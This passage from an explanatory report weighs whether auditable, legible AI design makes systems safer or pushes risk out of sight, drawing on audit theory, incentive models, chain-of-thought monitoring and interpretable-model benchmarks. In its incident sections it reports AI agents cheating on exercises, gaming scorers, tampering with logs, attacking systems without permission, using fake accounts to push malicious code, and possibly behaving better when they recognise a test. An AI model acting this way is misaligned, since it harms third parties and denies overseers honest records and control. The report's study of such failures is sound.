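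| Complex model, with limits on a summary aimed at group differences | Close to zero |

The simple model also predicted defaults considerably worse. This is weaker evidence against Rudin's view than it appears, because the simple model was a linear regression on a few variables, and Rudin regards linear models as too crude for a fair comparison. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does and knows how their aims differ. A regulator who looks for racial disparity may not notice that the lender is underestimating its losses in a recession. The regulator also has to decide when to check. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes checks before training, before deployment and after deployment.

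### Licensing a system without reading it

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, make a broader case against requiring AI systems to have readable workings. They accept that studying a model's internals produces useful evidence, but they consider it a fallacy to make that evidence the decisive condition for deployment. Medical authorities let surgeons operate without a theory of how each surgeon thinks, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

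One proposal sets six conditions for each use of an AI system. The use must stay within a declared domain, and someone must be able to check the outputs. Someone must monitor the system after release, and a named party must be accountable for it. Affected people need a way to appeal, and the operator needs preset triggers for withdrawing the system. Each condition scores 0 or 1, and the lowest score is the overall score, so a use must meet all six. A fully readable model would still fail if affected people had no way to appeal.

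The surgeon analogy is weaker in practice because the institutions that supervise surgeons already exist. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite a review that found a prospective study of performance after release in only 9.0% of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Where such monitoring is missing, a regulator who stops asking for readable workings loses a check that nothing else replaces.

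### What each approach leaves unchecked

An auditor can follow a readable model's calculation without learning whether the underlying records are accurate. A scorecard may add two points for a previous arrest, for example, but it doesn't show whether the police arrested the right person. Reading one model also doesn't establish why people default or reoffend, because another model with the same error rate might use different variables and refuse different applicants (the Rashomon effect).

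A proof of execution shows only that the declared model produced an answer, which may still be wrong. Song does not try to protect against false information from outside tools, or against a model that strategically shortens its own reasoning. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from social processes rather than code, so neither a random draw nor constraints set in advance can guarantee its absence. The hypothetical college could prove that it ran its lottery honestly even if most of the applicants in the draw came from the advantaged group.

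Sampling depends on a trustworthy record of the right answer. For the heating pad, that record is the manufacturer's own risk file. If engineers leave a hazard out of that file, an auditor will miss it whether they read the keyword program, verify a proof of the model's run or recheck the verdicts by hand.

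## The view that audits push risk out of sight

Critics of auditing worry that audits encourage organizations to leave risks out of their risk files, because a shorter file passes more easily. They mostly studied forests, schools and government offices, so their evidence applies to AI by analogy.

### A forest that officials could count

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott uses "legibility" more broadly than an AI auditor would. He calls a society or landscape legible if officials at the centre can record, tax and manage it without local knowledge. Early modern states made their populations legible with permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers. Scott likens such records to abridged maps, which cover only what interests the official. Officials also had the power to change the territory to match the map. For example, a land register recorded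 who held which field, but it also helped determine this, because the law enforced its categories.

Scott's main example is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood and wanted to know how much their forests would yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They put a nail in every tree, then used the number of nails left over to work out how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians calculated the volume of wood in a standard tree of each size, and foresters used the resulting tables to estimate the timber in a whole forest. The tables left out the grazing, firewood and medicines that peasants got from the forest, and almost all of its plants and animals.

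The damage began when foresters set out to grow a forest that suited the tables; the counting itself had done little harm. They cleared the underbrush and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of the same age. The first crop took about eighty years to mature and was a great commercial success, though peasants lost much of what they had gathered there. Later crops were poorer. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20–30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first spruces had apparently drawn on soil that the old mixed forest had built up, and by clearing away dead wood the foresters had removed the insects and birds that helped renew it. Uniform stands also suffered more from storms and pests. Foresters later put up nesting boxes and enlisted schoolchildren to tend ant colonies, with mixed results.

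The risk had moved into the soil, which no table recorded, and it eventually reduced the timber yield that the tables were supposed to protect. But Scott offers the forest as a metaphor, and a single case chosen for that purpose can show how risk gets displaced without showing how often that happens.

Scott thinks legibility leads to a catastrophe such as Soviet collectivisation or the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers only when three other conditions hold. Planners must have an uncritical faith that they can redesign society scientifically, which Scott calls high modernism. An authoritarian state must be willing to impose their designs by force, and civil society must be too weak to resist. Where those conditions are absent, Scott regards official simplification as an ordinary tool of government that makes public-health measures and poor relief possible.

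On this account, grand plans fail because formal rules omit the informal practices they depend on. In a work-to-rule strike, for example, employees nearly halt production by following every rule exactly.

### Organisations that prepare for inspection

Michael Power of the London School of Economics studied a similar reshaping inside organisations. Power, in *The Audit Society*, describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when a practice associated with company accounts spread to medicine, teaching and the environment. Organisations made themselves auditable, largely by creating numerical measures of their performance. Value-for-money audits, for example, promised to establish whether public policies achieved their aims, but in practice they tended to focus on measurable outputs and costs. That finding comes from a summary of Power's research for the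 REF, Britain's periodic assessment of university research. (Universities write such summaries because the assessment scores them on impact, so this one is itself a product of the audit society.)

In *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* (2026), Shore and Wright describe the same process from inside British universities. Staff assembled records and minutes for external auditors, and the pressure to meet measured targets pulled them away from teaching, research and pastoral care. This testimony is good evidence that academics felt their work was being distorted, but it doesn't show how much students lost.

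Power's vocabulary has spread far beyond accounting, as even Maltby, a critic, acknowledges in *There is no such thing as audit society*. It is harder to explain why the effects should last once people have noticed them. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers critics with a model of the audit trail in which producing auditable records helps to shape an organisation.

An earlier paper, Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), describes inspection as changing the work much less. Organisations adopt departments, procedures and programmes because outsiders expect them, and gain legitimacy from doing so whether or not the procedures help. The expected procedures often don't suit the work, so an organisation can keep its formal structure for outsiders while employees do the work informally, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. It then defines its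 goals so that nobody can easily check them. Hospitals, for instance, undertake to treat patients rather than cure them, and pay little attention to their cure rates. Inspection becomes ceremonial, and outside bodies often go along with this because accepting credentials at face value is more comfortable than finding out how the work is done.

Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where results are hard to assess. When customers can judge a product, an organisation has to be efficient to survive. By this reasoning, an AI company whose safety work outsiders cannot judge could set up every committee and publish every report that outsiders expect without changing how its engineers work. Meyer and Rowan decline to say whether decoupling does harm overall. Employees who are not inspected may work in good faith to get things right, and close inspection can damage that commitment.

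### Experts who must explain themselves

In lectures for the BBC in 2002, the philosopher Onora O'Neill warned that people who know the public will read their words may massage the truth. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks the damage can go further, because experts may stop doing things they cannot justify to outsiders, even when those things are right.

The argument starts with public transparency, which requires experts to justify their actions to people without their training. Such people cannot follow many of an expert's real reasons, because some rest on technical arguments and others are trained perceptions, as when an experienced paediatrician sees at a glance that a baby needs urgent care. This puts experts under pressure to rely on reasons that outsiders can follow, which are often the reasons a beginner would use.

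Nguyen distinguishes three responses to this pressure. In deception, a doctor acts on trained judgment and invents an acceptable reason for the paperwork. In limitation, the doctor considers only treatments with a publicly acceptable justification, but still uses judgment to choose among them. In guidance, the doctor adopts the public criterion as a reason for choosing, and may eventually care about little else. The effect also depends on what the overseers examine. Checking results leaves experts free to choose their methods, while checking their reasoning intrudes further.

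Several of Nguyen's examples involve measures that looked sensible to outsiders. The website Charity Navigator long rated charities chiefly on low overheads, and charities responded by cutting so many staff that the charities became less effective. The US State Department judged countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A government that prevented trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict and would appear to be failing.

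Nguyen argues that better measures would not necessarily fix the problem, because choosing a good measure often takes the same expertise as doing the work. Some outcomes can be judged without expertise, though. For example, anyone can tell whether a bridge has fallen down. An AI system's safety record is easier to judge if its failures are quick and visible, like a bridge collapse, than if they are subtle or slow, as with the charity.

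Nguyen doesn't conclude that AI developers should escape scrutiny, and calls transparency "particularly justified" for COMPAS, the program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Its developers had to choose between conceptions of fairness, and machine-learning experts have no special authority on that choice. The argument is stronger against a rule requiring every decision to come with reasons a layperson can follow. Under such a rule, a hospital might ignore a warning sign that its radiologists recognise reliably but cannot put into words.

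### Effort that follows the measurement

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models the mechanism mathematically without assuming bureaucracy or dishonesty. In the model, an employer pays someone who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The paper opens with the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the tests covered.

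Let B₁ be the value to the employer of one more unit of measured effort, and B₂ the value of one more unit of unmeasured effort. Let k be the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If the measurement is exact, their result reduces to

best reward per unit of measured effort = B₁ − kB₂.

Suppose a unit of measured teaching is worth 5, a unit of unmeasured teaching is worth 4, and each extra unit of the first displaces half a unit of the second. The best reward for a unit of measured teaching is then 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. If each unit displaced 1.25 units or more, the employer should offer no reward for test scores. Doing one task may also make the other easier, in which case the employer should pay more than 5.

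An extreme case explains why builders who renovate homes seldom earn a bonus for finishing on time. In this case, the client can measure speed but not attention to detail, a careless job is worthless, and the builder finds both kinds of effort equally tiring. Even a small bonus for finishing on time will then shift all the builder's effort to speed. A fixed fee is therefore the best contract, as long as the builder takes enough pride or pleasure in the work to do some of it without a bonus.

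The same reasoning applies to risk. Suppose the heating-pad manufacturer has ten engineer-weeks to spend. An auditor examines the document checker and the booklet, and nobody examines the risk file. If engineers spend x weeks on the audited part and y on the unaudited part, the expected numbers of injuries a year from these parts are 6/(1 + x) and 6/(1 + y), respectively.

| Weeks on audited part | Weeks on unaudited part | Audited risk | Unaudited risk | Total risk |
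|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.55 | 6 | 6.55 |

When the manufacturer moves from an even split to nine weeks on the audited part and one on the unaudited part, the auditor correctly records a 40% improvement in the audited part, but total risk rises by 80%. This happens without anyone lying to the auditor.

This result assumes that work on one part does not improve the other. Suppose instead that each week spent on the audited part also improves the risk file as much as half a week of direct work on it, perhaps because engineers who rewrite warnings notice missing hazards. The nine-to-one split then gives 0.6 + 6/6.5, or about 1.5 injuries, and the even split gives 1 + 6/8.5, or about 1.7, so the nine-to-one split is now safer. Much of the disagreement about displacement is therefore about whether the work that auditors reward helps or crowds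 out the work they cannot see.

### What the view predicts about AI

This view claims that audits change where risk lies. To test it, researchers would compare AI systems before and after a new audit requirement, or similar systems with and without one, and measure harm independently of the audit's own records. Finding a fault outside an audit's scope doesn't confirm the view, since the fault may have been there before the audit began. The evidence to look for would also depend on which of the critics' proposed mechanisms was being tested.

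| Mechanism | What should happen after a new audit requirement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted effort | The audited part becomes safer and other parts become more dangerous | The other parts stay as safe as before, or improve |
| Decoupling | The records improve, but practice and total harm hardly change | Surprise inspections show that practice has changed to match the records |
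| Lost expert judgment | Decisions become easier to justify but worse in difficult cases | People who must explain their decisions do just as well in difficult cases |

If audits divert effort, the shift should also be larger when more money depends on the audit and when the same staff handle the audited and unaudited work. Finding that high-stakes audits displace no more risk than low-stakes ones would count against the theory. Places to look for displacement include certified software in aviation, defence and cryptography, and hidden channels in AI models.

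The view cannot be refuted if its supporters treat every improvement as proof that the risk has moved elsewhere. They need to name the unaudited part in advance and say what would show that it had become more dangerous.

### Abuse in systems that nobody can read

Defenders of auditing reply that opacity also harms people, and Scott's own history supports them. The seventeenth-century French crown had no reliable record of who could afford to pay taxes, so it relied on improvised levies and forced loans, and sometimes billeted troops on communities, often ruining the towns. Scott also accepts that local, practical knowledge is often tied to domination and exclusion, and Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption and bias.

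These are reasons to compare an audited system with what would exist without the audit. An unaudited manufacturer might spend only four weeks on safety instead of ten. With two weeks on each part, total risk would be 2 + 2 = 4. An audit that induced it to spend ten weeks would reduce total risk to 3.6, even with nine of those weeks on the audited part. So an audit can displace risk and still be worth having. But it would still draw effort away from the unaudited part, and the manufacturer could have reduced total risk to 2 by splitting the same ten weeks evenly.

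### Coercion and ordinary incentives

Scott's four conditions help to explain why comparing an AI audit with forced collectivisation would be a mistake. His worst cases involved authoritarian states and people who could not resist them, whereas an AI company can lobby a regulator or take it to court, and customers and journalists can complain about the company.

The reply doesn't rule out smaller losses. Scott gives conditions for a full-scale disaster, not for a 20–30% fall in timber production, and says that markets also impose uniformity when that is profitable. The contract that Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse is voluntary on both sides. A company that wants to sell its system has enough reason to concentrate on whatever its auditor measures.

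### Wider scopes and random checks

If the auditor also examined the risk file and gave both parts equal weight, the manufacturer would return to an even split. But every extension of the audit takes time, and Nguyen points out that overseers with too much to examine fall back on simple measures even when they have the expertise to do better. A wider audit can therefore easily become shallower. Expert auditors help because they can follow more of the reasons behind a decision, but the public then has to trust them, and they may come to sympathise with the industry they oversee.

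When some tasks are hard to measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting them in a separate job. One worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and has strong incentives, and another does the rest with weaker incentives or none. An AI company could assign one team to meet the auditor's targets and leave another free to look for failures that nobody has listed. Engineers could no longer neglect one task for the other, although a manager could still cut the second team's budget to pay for the first.

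Random checks are cheaper than auditing everything. Suppose the auditor examines one part each year, choosing the checker with 90% probability and the risk file with 10%, and the manufacturer minimises the risk it expects the auditor to find:

0.9 × 6/(1 + x) + 0.1 × 6/(1 + y), with x + y = 10.

If there is a one-in-ten chance that the auditor will open the file, the manufacturer does best to spend eight weeks on the checker and two on the file, for a total risk of about 2.7 (0.67 + 2). If it knew that the auditor would never open the file, and cared only about the audit, it would spend all ten weeks on the checker and total risk would be 6.55. Even a small chance of inspection removes most of the excess risk because the first weeks of work on a neglected part reduce risk the most.

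The calculation assumes that the auditor knows the risk file exists and can measure the danger in it. Only someone who understands heating pads can recognise a missing hazard, and no sampling scheme will select a part the auditor has never heard of. Counting the burns customers report avoids this difficulty because it includes harm from parts nobody thought to list. Such counts work less well when harm is rare or slow to appear. German foresters measured the outcome they cared about, yet the spruce still looked like a success for about the first eighty years.

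## The view that auditable design makes systems safer

An audit can displace some risk and still leave people safer overall, as happened when an audit led the heating-pad manufacturer to spend ten weeks on safety instead of four. Supporters of auditable design think people usually end up safer. They expect engineers to find more faults before release, investigators to learn more from accidents, and developers to notice when a new version is worse than the last. They also expect affected people to challenge mistakes, and companies to take more care when outsiders will look. These are claims about what people do with an auditable system, and any of them could be false.

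### Faults found before release

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that found safety problems in unreleased models. The developers then fixed the problems. So outside testing can lead to safety fixes, although these examples don't establish how many faults the testers missed or how much harm the fixes prevented.

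Outsiders can find some faults in AI systems without any special design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity exercises that AISI ran before OpenAI released the model. With the model's protective filters switched off, AISI recorded whether the model attacked targets without permission. The model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI needed early access to the model for this test, but didn't need to follow the model's calculations.

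Readable design matters more when a system's behaviour looks fine. The pneumonia network that rated asthmatics as low-risk, for example, would have passed an accuracy test on past patients.

### Working out what went wrong

In July 2026 OpenAI gave cybersecurity exercises to tens of thousands of AI agents, models that act on their own through software tools. According to Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, about 1,200 of them used a message board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave Redwood and the non-profit evaluator METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR (2026) visited OpenAI three times, the last time to collect a fuller set of transcripts after pointing out gaps. Greenblatt (2026) recounts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the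 investigators found the agents had taken less than four hours to develop a universal way to cheat on the exercises, and had then spent days trying to trick the scoring program.

The transcripts included the agents' raw chains of thought, so the investigators could study the agents' plans as well as their actions. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, put the cost of the AI models METR used to read the material at roughly $400,000 in credits, and METR doubted whether those models were reliable. The agents had also tried to tamper with logs, and an investigator can't rely on a log that the system under investigation can edit.

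In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) say an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. They look for three kinds of cause, each of which suggests a different repair. If an agent reads a malicious web page and leaks private data, the causes are the hostile page, the agent's mistaking its text for an instruction, and possibly the developer's poor filtering of inputs.

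Even full records may not reveal the cause of a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, which then began to flatter users excessively. OpenAI had every record of its own work, but could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined badly.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

When the heating-pad manufacturer updates its small model, it can run 500 old booklets through both versions. If both are deterministic and 12 verdicts differ, the update caused all 12 differences, and a reviewer has to read only those booklets. If the manufacturer instead used a frontier model whose verdict changes between any two runs on 2% of booklets, about ten verdicts would differ even without an update, and it would need many more runs to separate the update's effect from chance.

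A comparison can also mislead if the newer model recognises the test. In July 2026, during testing by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and set up fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in later tests, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The improvement implies that the newer models are safer in use only if it came from better training.

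Reading the model's reasoning didn't fully resolve what had happened either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

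### Errors that people can contest

Rudin's argument for interpretable models is partly about typing. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the COMPAS reoffending score needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a survey is

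1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%.

For a rule with three inputs, the chance is about 3%. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of short rules, because one wrong entry out of 130 may barely affect a score, while one out of three could easily change the decision. But a judge or defendant can check three entries in a minute, and few people will check 130.

*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed the wrong entry only afterwards, and he couldn't get the decision changed because the formula was secret and he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. He needed more than a list of his inputs, but he didn't necessarily need a readable formula. If the company had rerun the program with the entry corrected, he would have learned whether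 the mistake changed his score.

The same paper includes a case that counts against relying on simplicity. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system, and his score came out too low. The court released him, and he murdered a bystander before his trial. Anyone could have checked the score, but the defendant had no reason to complain about it. A right to contest decisions mainly corrects errors that hurt the person contesting them, so someone else has to look for the rest.

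### The case for auditing frontier companies

Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to check the safety and security claims of frontier AI companies, with deep access to unpublished information. They argue that a company's own staff may fall into groupthink, and that competition pressures safety teams to approve releases early. An outside auditor is less exposed to both problems, and one who works with several companies can share what each has learned with the others.

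They also suggest, as a possibility rather than a finding, that companies expecting an independent review may invest in safeguards earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that the extra care will go to whatever the auditor measures. To address this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its governance, its computing hardware and the models it uses only internally. Internal models do cause problems. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, for which four companies shared their most capable internal models, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

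The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they have more access and take less on trust. At the fourth, they could rule out any deception by the company that would matter to their conclusions. The top two levels are not yet technically feasible, and Brundage and colleagues call for research to make them so. Reaching those levels will require systems designed to be auditable as well as better access for auditors.

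Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they know the practice well and stand to gain from more of it. They are frank about its weaknesses. A finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard show the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients for their income. And if only some companies submit to audits, they bear a cost that less careful companies avoid.

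### Readable reasoning as an opportunity

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the best-known safety argument for legible language models in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations. They call readable reasoning a "unique opportunity" for safety because an automated monitor can read a model's chain of thought and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

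Models write such things down for two reasons. Nearly all frontier models use the transformer architecture, which processes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Only the written text can carry a result from the later layers back to the earlier ones, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through it. Models also often write out their reasoning on easier tasks that they could do without writing. Monitoring that relies on this tendency is less dependable, because training could remove it.

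Korbak and colleagues identify several ways to lose the opportunity:

- Developers may reward a model only for correct answers on such a scale that its reasoning drifts away from ordinary English.
- They may train the reasoning itself to look good, which could make it a less faithful account of how the model decides.
- They may train only the final answers to look good and still change the reasoning, since many of the same parameters produce both.
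- They may adopt new architectures that can do long reasoning without text.

The paper recommends that developers measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results and consider them when training and releasing models. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version. The paper allows that some loss of monitorability might be worthwhile, for instance if supervising a model's reasoning made the model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor. It doesn't recommend showing the reasoning to users. Companies that did so might feel pressure to train the reasoning to look safe, and outside scrutiny would then make it less informative without making developers more careful.

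Harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence that a model is safe, because the model may do the harmful reasoning without writing it down. Models also seem to be getting harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found in AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) offers some hope that developers can restore monitorability by training for it directly, though how well the gains survive further training is unknown.

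### When a less accurate system is safer

All of this could make a system safer even if auditable design costs some accuracy. Whether it does depends on the formula

residual error = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught).

Suppose an opaque system errs in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 30% of its errors, which leaves uncaught errors in 2% × 0.7 = 1.4% of cases. A legible system errs in 3% of cases, but reviewers catch 70% of its errors, which leaves 3% × 0.3 = 0.9%. The legible system is safer as long as reviewers catch more than about 53% of its errors, because 3% × (1 − 0.53) is about 1.4%. This threshold rises with the legible system's error rate.

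| Legible system's error rate | Share of errors that reviewers must catch to match the opaque system |
|---|---|
| 2% | 30% |
| 3% | 53% |
| 4% | 65% |
| 6% | 77% |

A sufficiently accurate opaque system can be safer than a legible one even if nobody catches any of its errors. If its error rate fell to 0.8%, it would beat the legible system's 0.9% without any reviewers. Something like this may be happening at the frontier. Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, object that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". The formula doesn't support a rule that general. But they are worried about agents that conspire to break into computer systems, and a low average error rate does little to address that concern if the remaining errors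 include such attacks.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but they rarely are. *The Secrets of Machine Learning (2019)* points out that in high-stakes decisions even one false positive or false negative could be too many. In 100,000 cases, the opaque system leaves 1,400 uncaught errors and the legible one leaves 900. But if reviewers catch the conspicuous mistakes and miss the subtle, dangerous ones, the legible system's uncaught errors might be twice as harmful on average as the opaque system's. The legible system would then do more damage overall.

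The formula leaves out errors outside the audit's scope. If staff neglected other work to keep the system legible, and this caused more than 500 additional errors of similar severity, the advantage would disappear.

Checking also takes time, and reviewers have to correct 2,100 errors from the legible system, against 600 from the opaque one. In a hospital, the extra work could delay treatment or limit how many patients the service can accept, which may harm those patients even if the system makes no error. Reviewers can also overturn correct answers. If they overturned slightly more than 0.5% of the legible system's 97,000 correct answers and none of the opaque system's, they would add 500 errors and cancel the benefit.

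### Where the four views part

The four views disagree mostly about matters of fact, and the answers may differ between a credit scorecard and an AI agent.

| Question | What turns on it | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| How much accuracy, speed or money does an auditable version cost? | Whether developers face a real sacrifice or can avoid most of it | Comparisons of readable and opaque models on the same data, and of language models with and without exact repeatability |
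| Do people catch more errors when they can follow a system? | Whether a less accurate system can be the safer one | Experiments in which reviewers check outputs that contain known errors |
| Does work on the audited parts improve the other parts or crowd out work on them? | Whether audits reduce total risk or mainly move it | Measurements of harm outside the audit's scope, before and after audits begin |
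| Does a model's written reasoning reveal what determined its behaviour, and will it continue to? | Whether monitors can rely on a chain of thought | Tests of whether monitors detect misbehaviour that researchers already know about |
| Do organisations repair the faults that auditors find? | Whether finding faults makes anyone safer | Repair records and accident rates in industries that already certify software |

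## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

The loss in accuracy depends mostly on the kind of data. On tables of patients or loan applicants, where every column already means something to a person, the best interpretable models often predict about as well as opaque ones. Matching opaque models is much harder with images, audio and text. OpenAI has trained language models whose workings people can partly follow, but those models are small and inefficient.

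### Models that a person can add up

Recent comparisons on tables often use generalised additive models, or GAMs. A GAM has a separate curve for each column of the table. To score a case, it takes one number from each curve and adds them up. *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced a GAM called the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), gives the basic formula:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

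Here E[y] is the predicted average outcome, β₀ is a starting value and f_j is the curve for column j. The function g converts the prediction to the scale on which these terms are added. For a yes-or-no outcome, g typically converts a probability p to log(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose a hospital uses a GAM with three columns to predict whether a patient in intensive care will die.

| Term | Patient's value | Points |
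|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.0 |
| Age | 80 | +0.9 |
| Blood oxygenation | Low | +0.7 |
| Blood pressure | Normal | −0.2 |
| Total | | −0.6 |

A total of −0.6 means a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.6), or about 35%. If the patient's oxygenation improved enough to change its contribution to −0.1, the total would be −1.4 and the probability about 20%. A doctor could work out both figures from printed curves. Each curve depends on one column, so a plot of it shows everything the model does with that column. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) plots such a curve for the blood oxygenation of real intensive-care patients. A GAM trained on the pneumonia records described earlier would probably give asthma negative points, which a doctor could notice on the plot.

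Older GAMs mostly used smooth curves. The EBM builds each curve from many small decision trees, which can follow sudden jumps and finer detail. It can also add terms for a few pairs of columns, such as extra points for patients who are both old and feverish. An auditor can view each of these terms as a heatmap. The EBM still cannot represent a pattern that depends on three or more columns at once.

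Pair terms make the curves harder to interpret. An engineer could add 0.1 to the age curve for everyone over 80 and subtract 0.1 from the over-80 row of the heatmap for age and temperature. Every prediction would stay the same, but old age would look more dangerous. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) warns that a variable's apparent contribution can change in this way when a developer adds pair terms. Different GAM methods can also produce quite different curves from the same intensive-care records. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found this even for two methods that both use boosted trees. An auditor can therefore trust the curves to describe how the model calculates its predictions, but not what makes patients die.

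### The gap on tables

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on twenty benchmark tables. Over 68,500 runs, they searched extensively for good model settings and used cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tables. This conclusion is compatible with opaque models being more accurate on some tables.

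Some of the differences are tiny. *InterpretML* compared the EBM with XGBoost, an opaque model that combines many decision trees, on five datasets. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The EBM did better on three, tied on one and lost on one. Its largest win was 0.916 to 0.870, and its only loss was 0.975 to 0.981. But this test accompanied the EBM's launch, and five datasets are too few to support a strong conclusion.

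*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviews 143 papers that tried both GAMs and neural networks on the same real data, covering 430 datasets. The original researchers preferred the neural network on 27% of the datasets and the GAM on 19%. They rated the two equal on 9% and gave no clear verdict on the rest. Doohan and colleagues also analysed the reported scores and found that neither method consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more rows or columns, although this advantage narrowed over time.

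Many of those neural networks made for a weak comparison, however. Among the datasets for which papers reported the number of hidden layers (the layers of calculation between input and output), 70% were tested with a network that had only one. The median dataset had 1,400 cases and seven columns. The accuracy gap might be larger for a bank with a million customers and a modern network.

An earlier study in the *Journal of Big Data*, *The Non-Linear Nature of the Cost of Comprehensibility*, tested models simpler than GAMs, such as short sets of rules, small decision trees and simple linear equations. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a model of this kind lost no accuracy on almost 70% of nearly 100 classification datasets and lost some on the rest.

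Opaque models have the clearest advantage when an outcome depends on complicated combinations of columns. *NODE-GAM* (2021) includes tests on six datasets with more than 500,000 cases each. On two of them, which involve detecting Higgs bosons and guessing a song's release year from its sound, an opaque neural network substantially beat every GAM. *NODE-GAM* suggests that combinations of three or more columns may explain the difference. The EBM could not run on a dataset with 2,000 columns, even with 120 GB of memory.

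Opaque models also took the top four places in a demanding recent benchmark. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested sixteen models, including the EBM, on 51 datasets selected from 1,053. It tried 200 random settings for most models and then combined several versions of each. The top four were TabM, LightGBM, RealMLP and CatBoost. On datasets with up to 10,000 training cases, TabPFNv2, an opaque neural network pretrained for use on new tables, ranked first. This result matters because Doohan and colleagues found GAMs most competitive on small datasets, but their review compared GAMs mainly with much simpler networks.

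*TabArena*'s main ranking reflects how often one model beats another, not by how much. A lead of 400 rating points means the stronger model should win about 91% of the time, but all of those wins could be by margins too small to matter to a hospital or bank.

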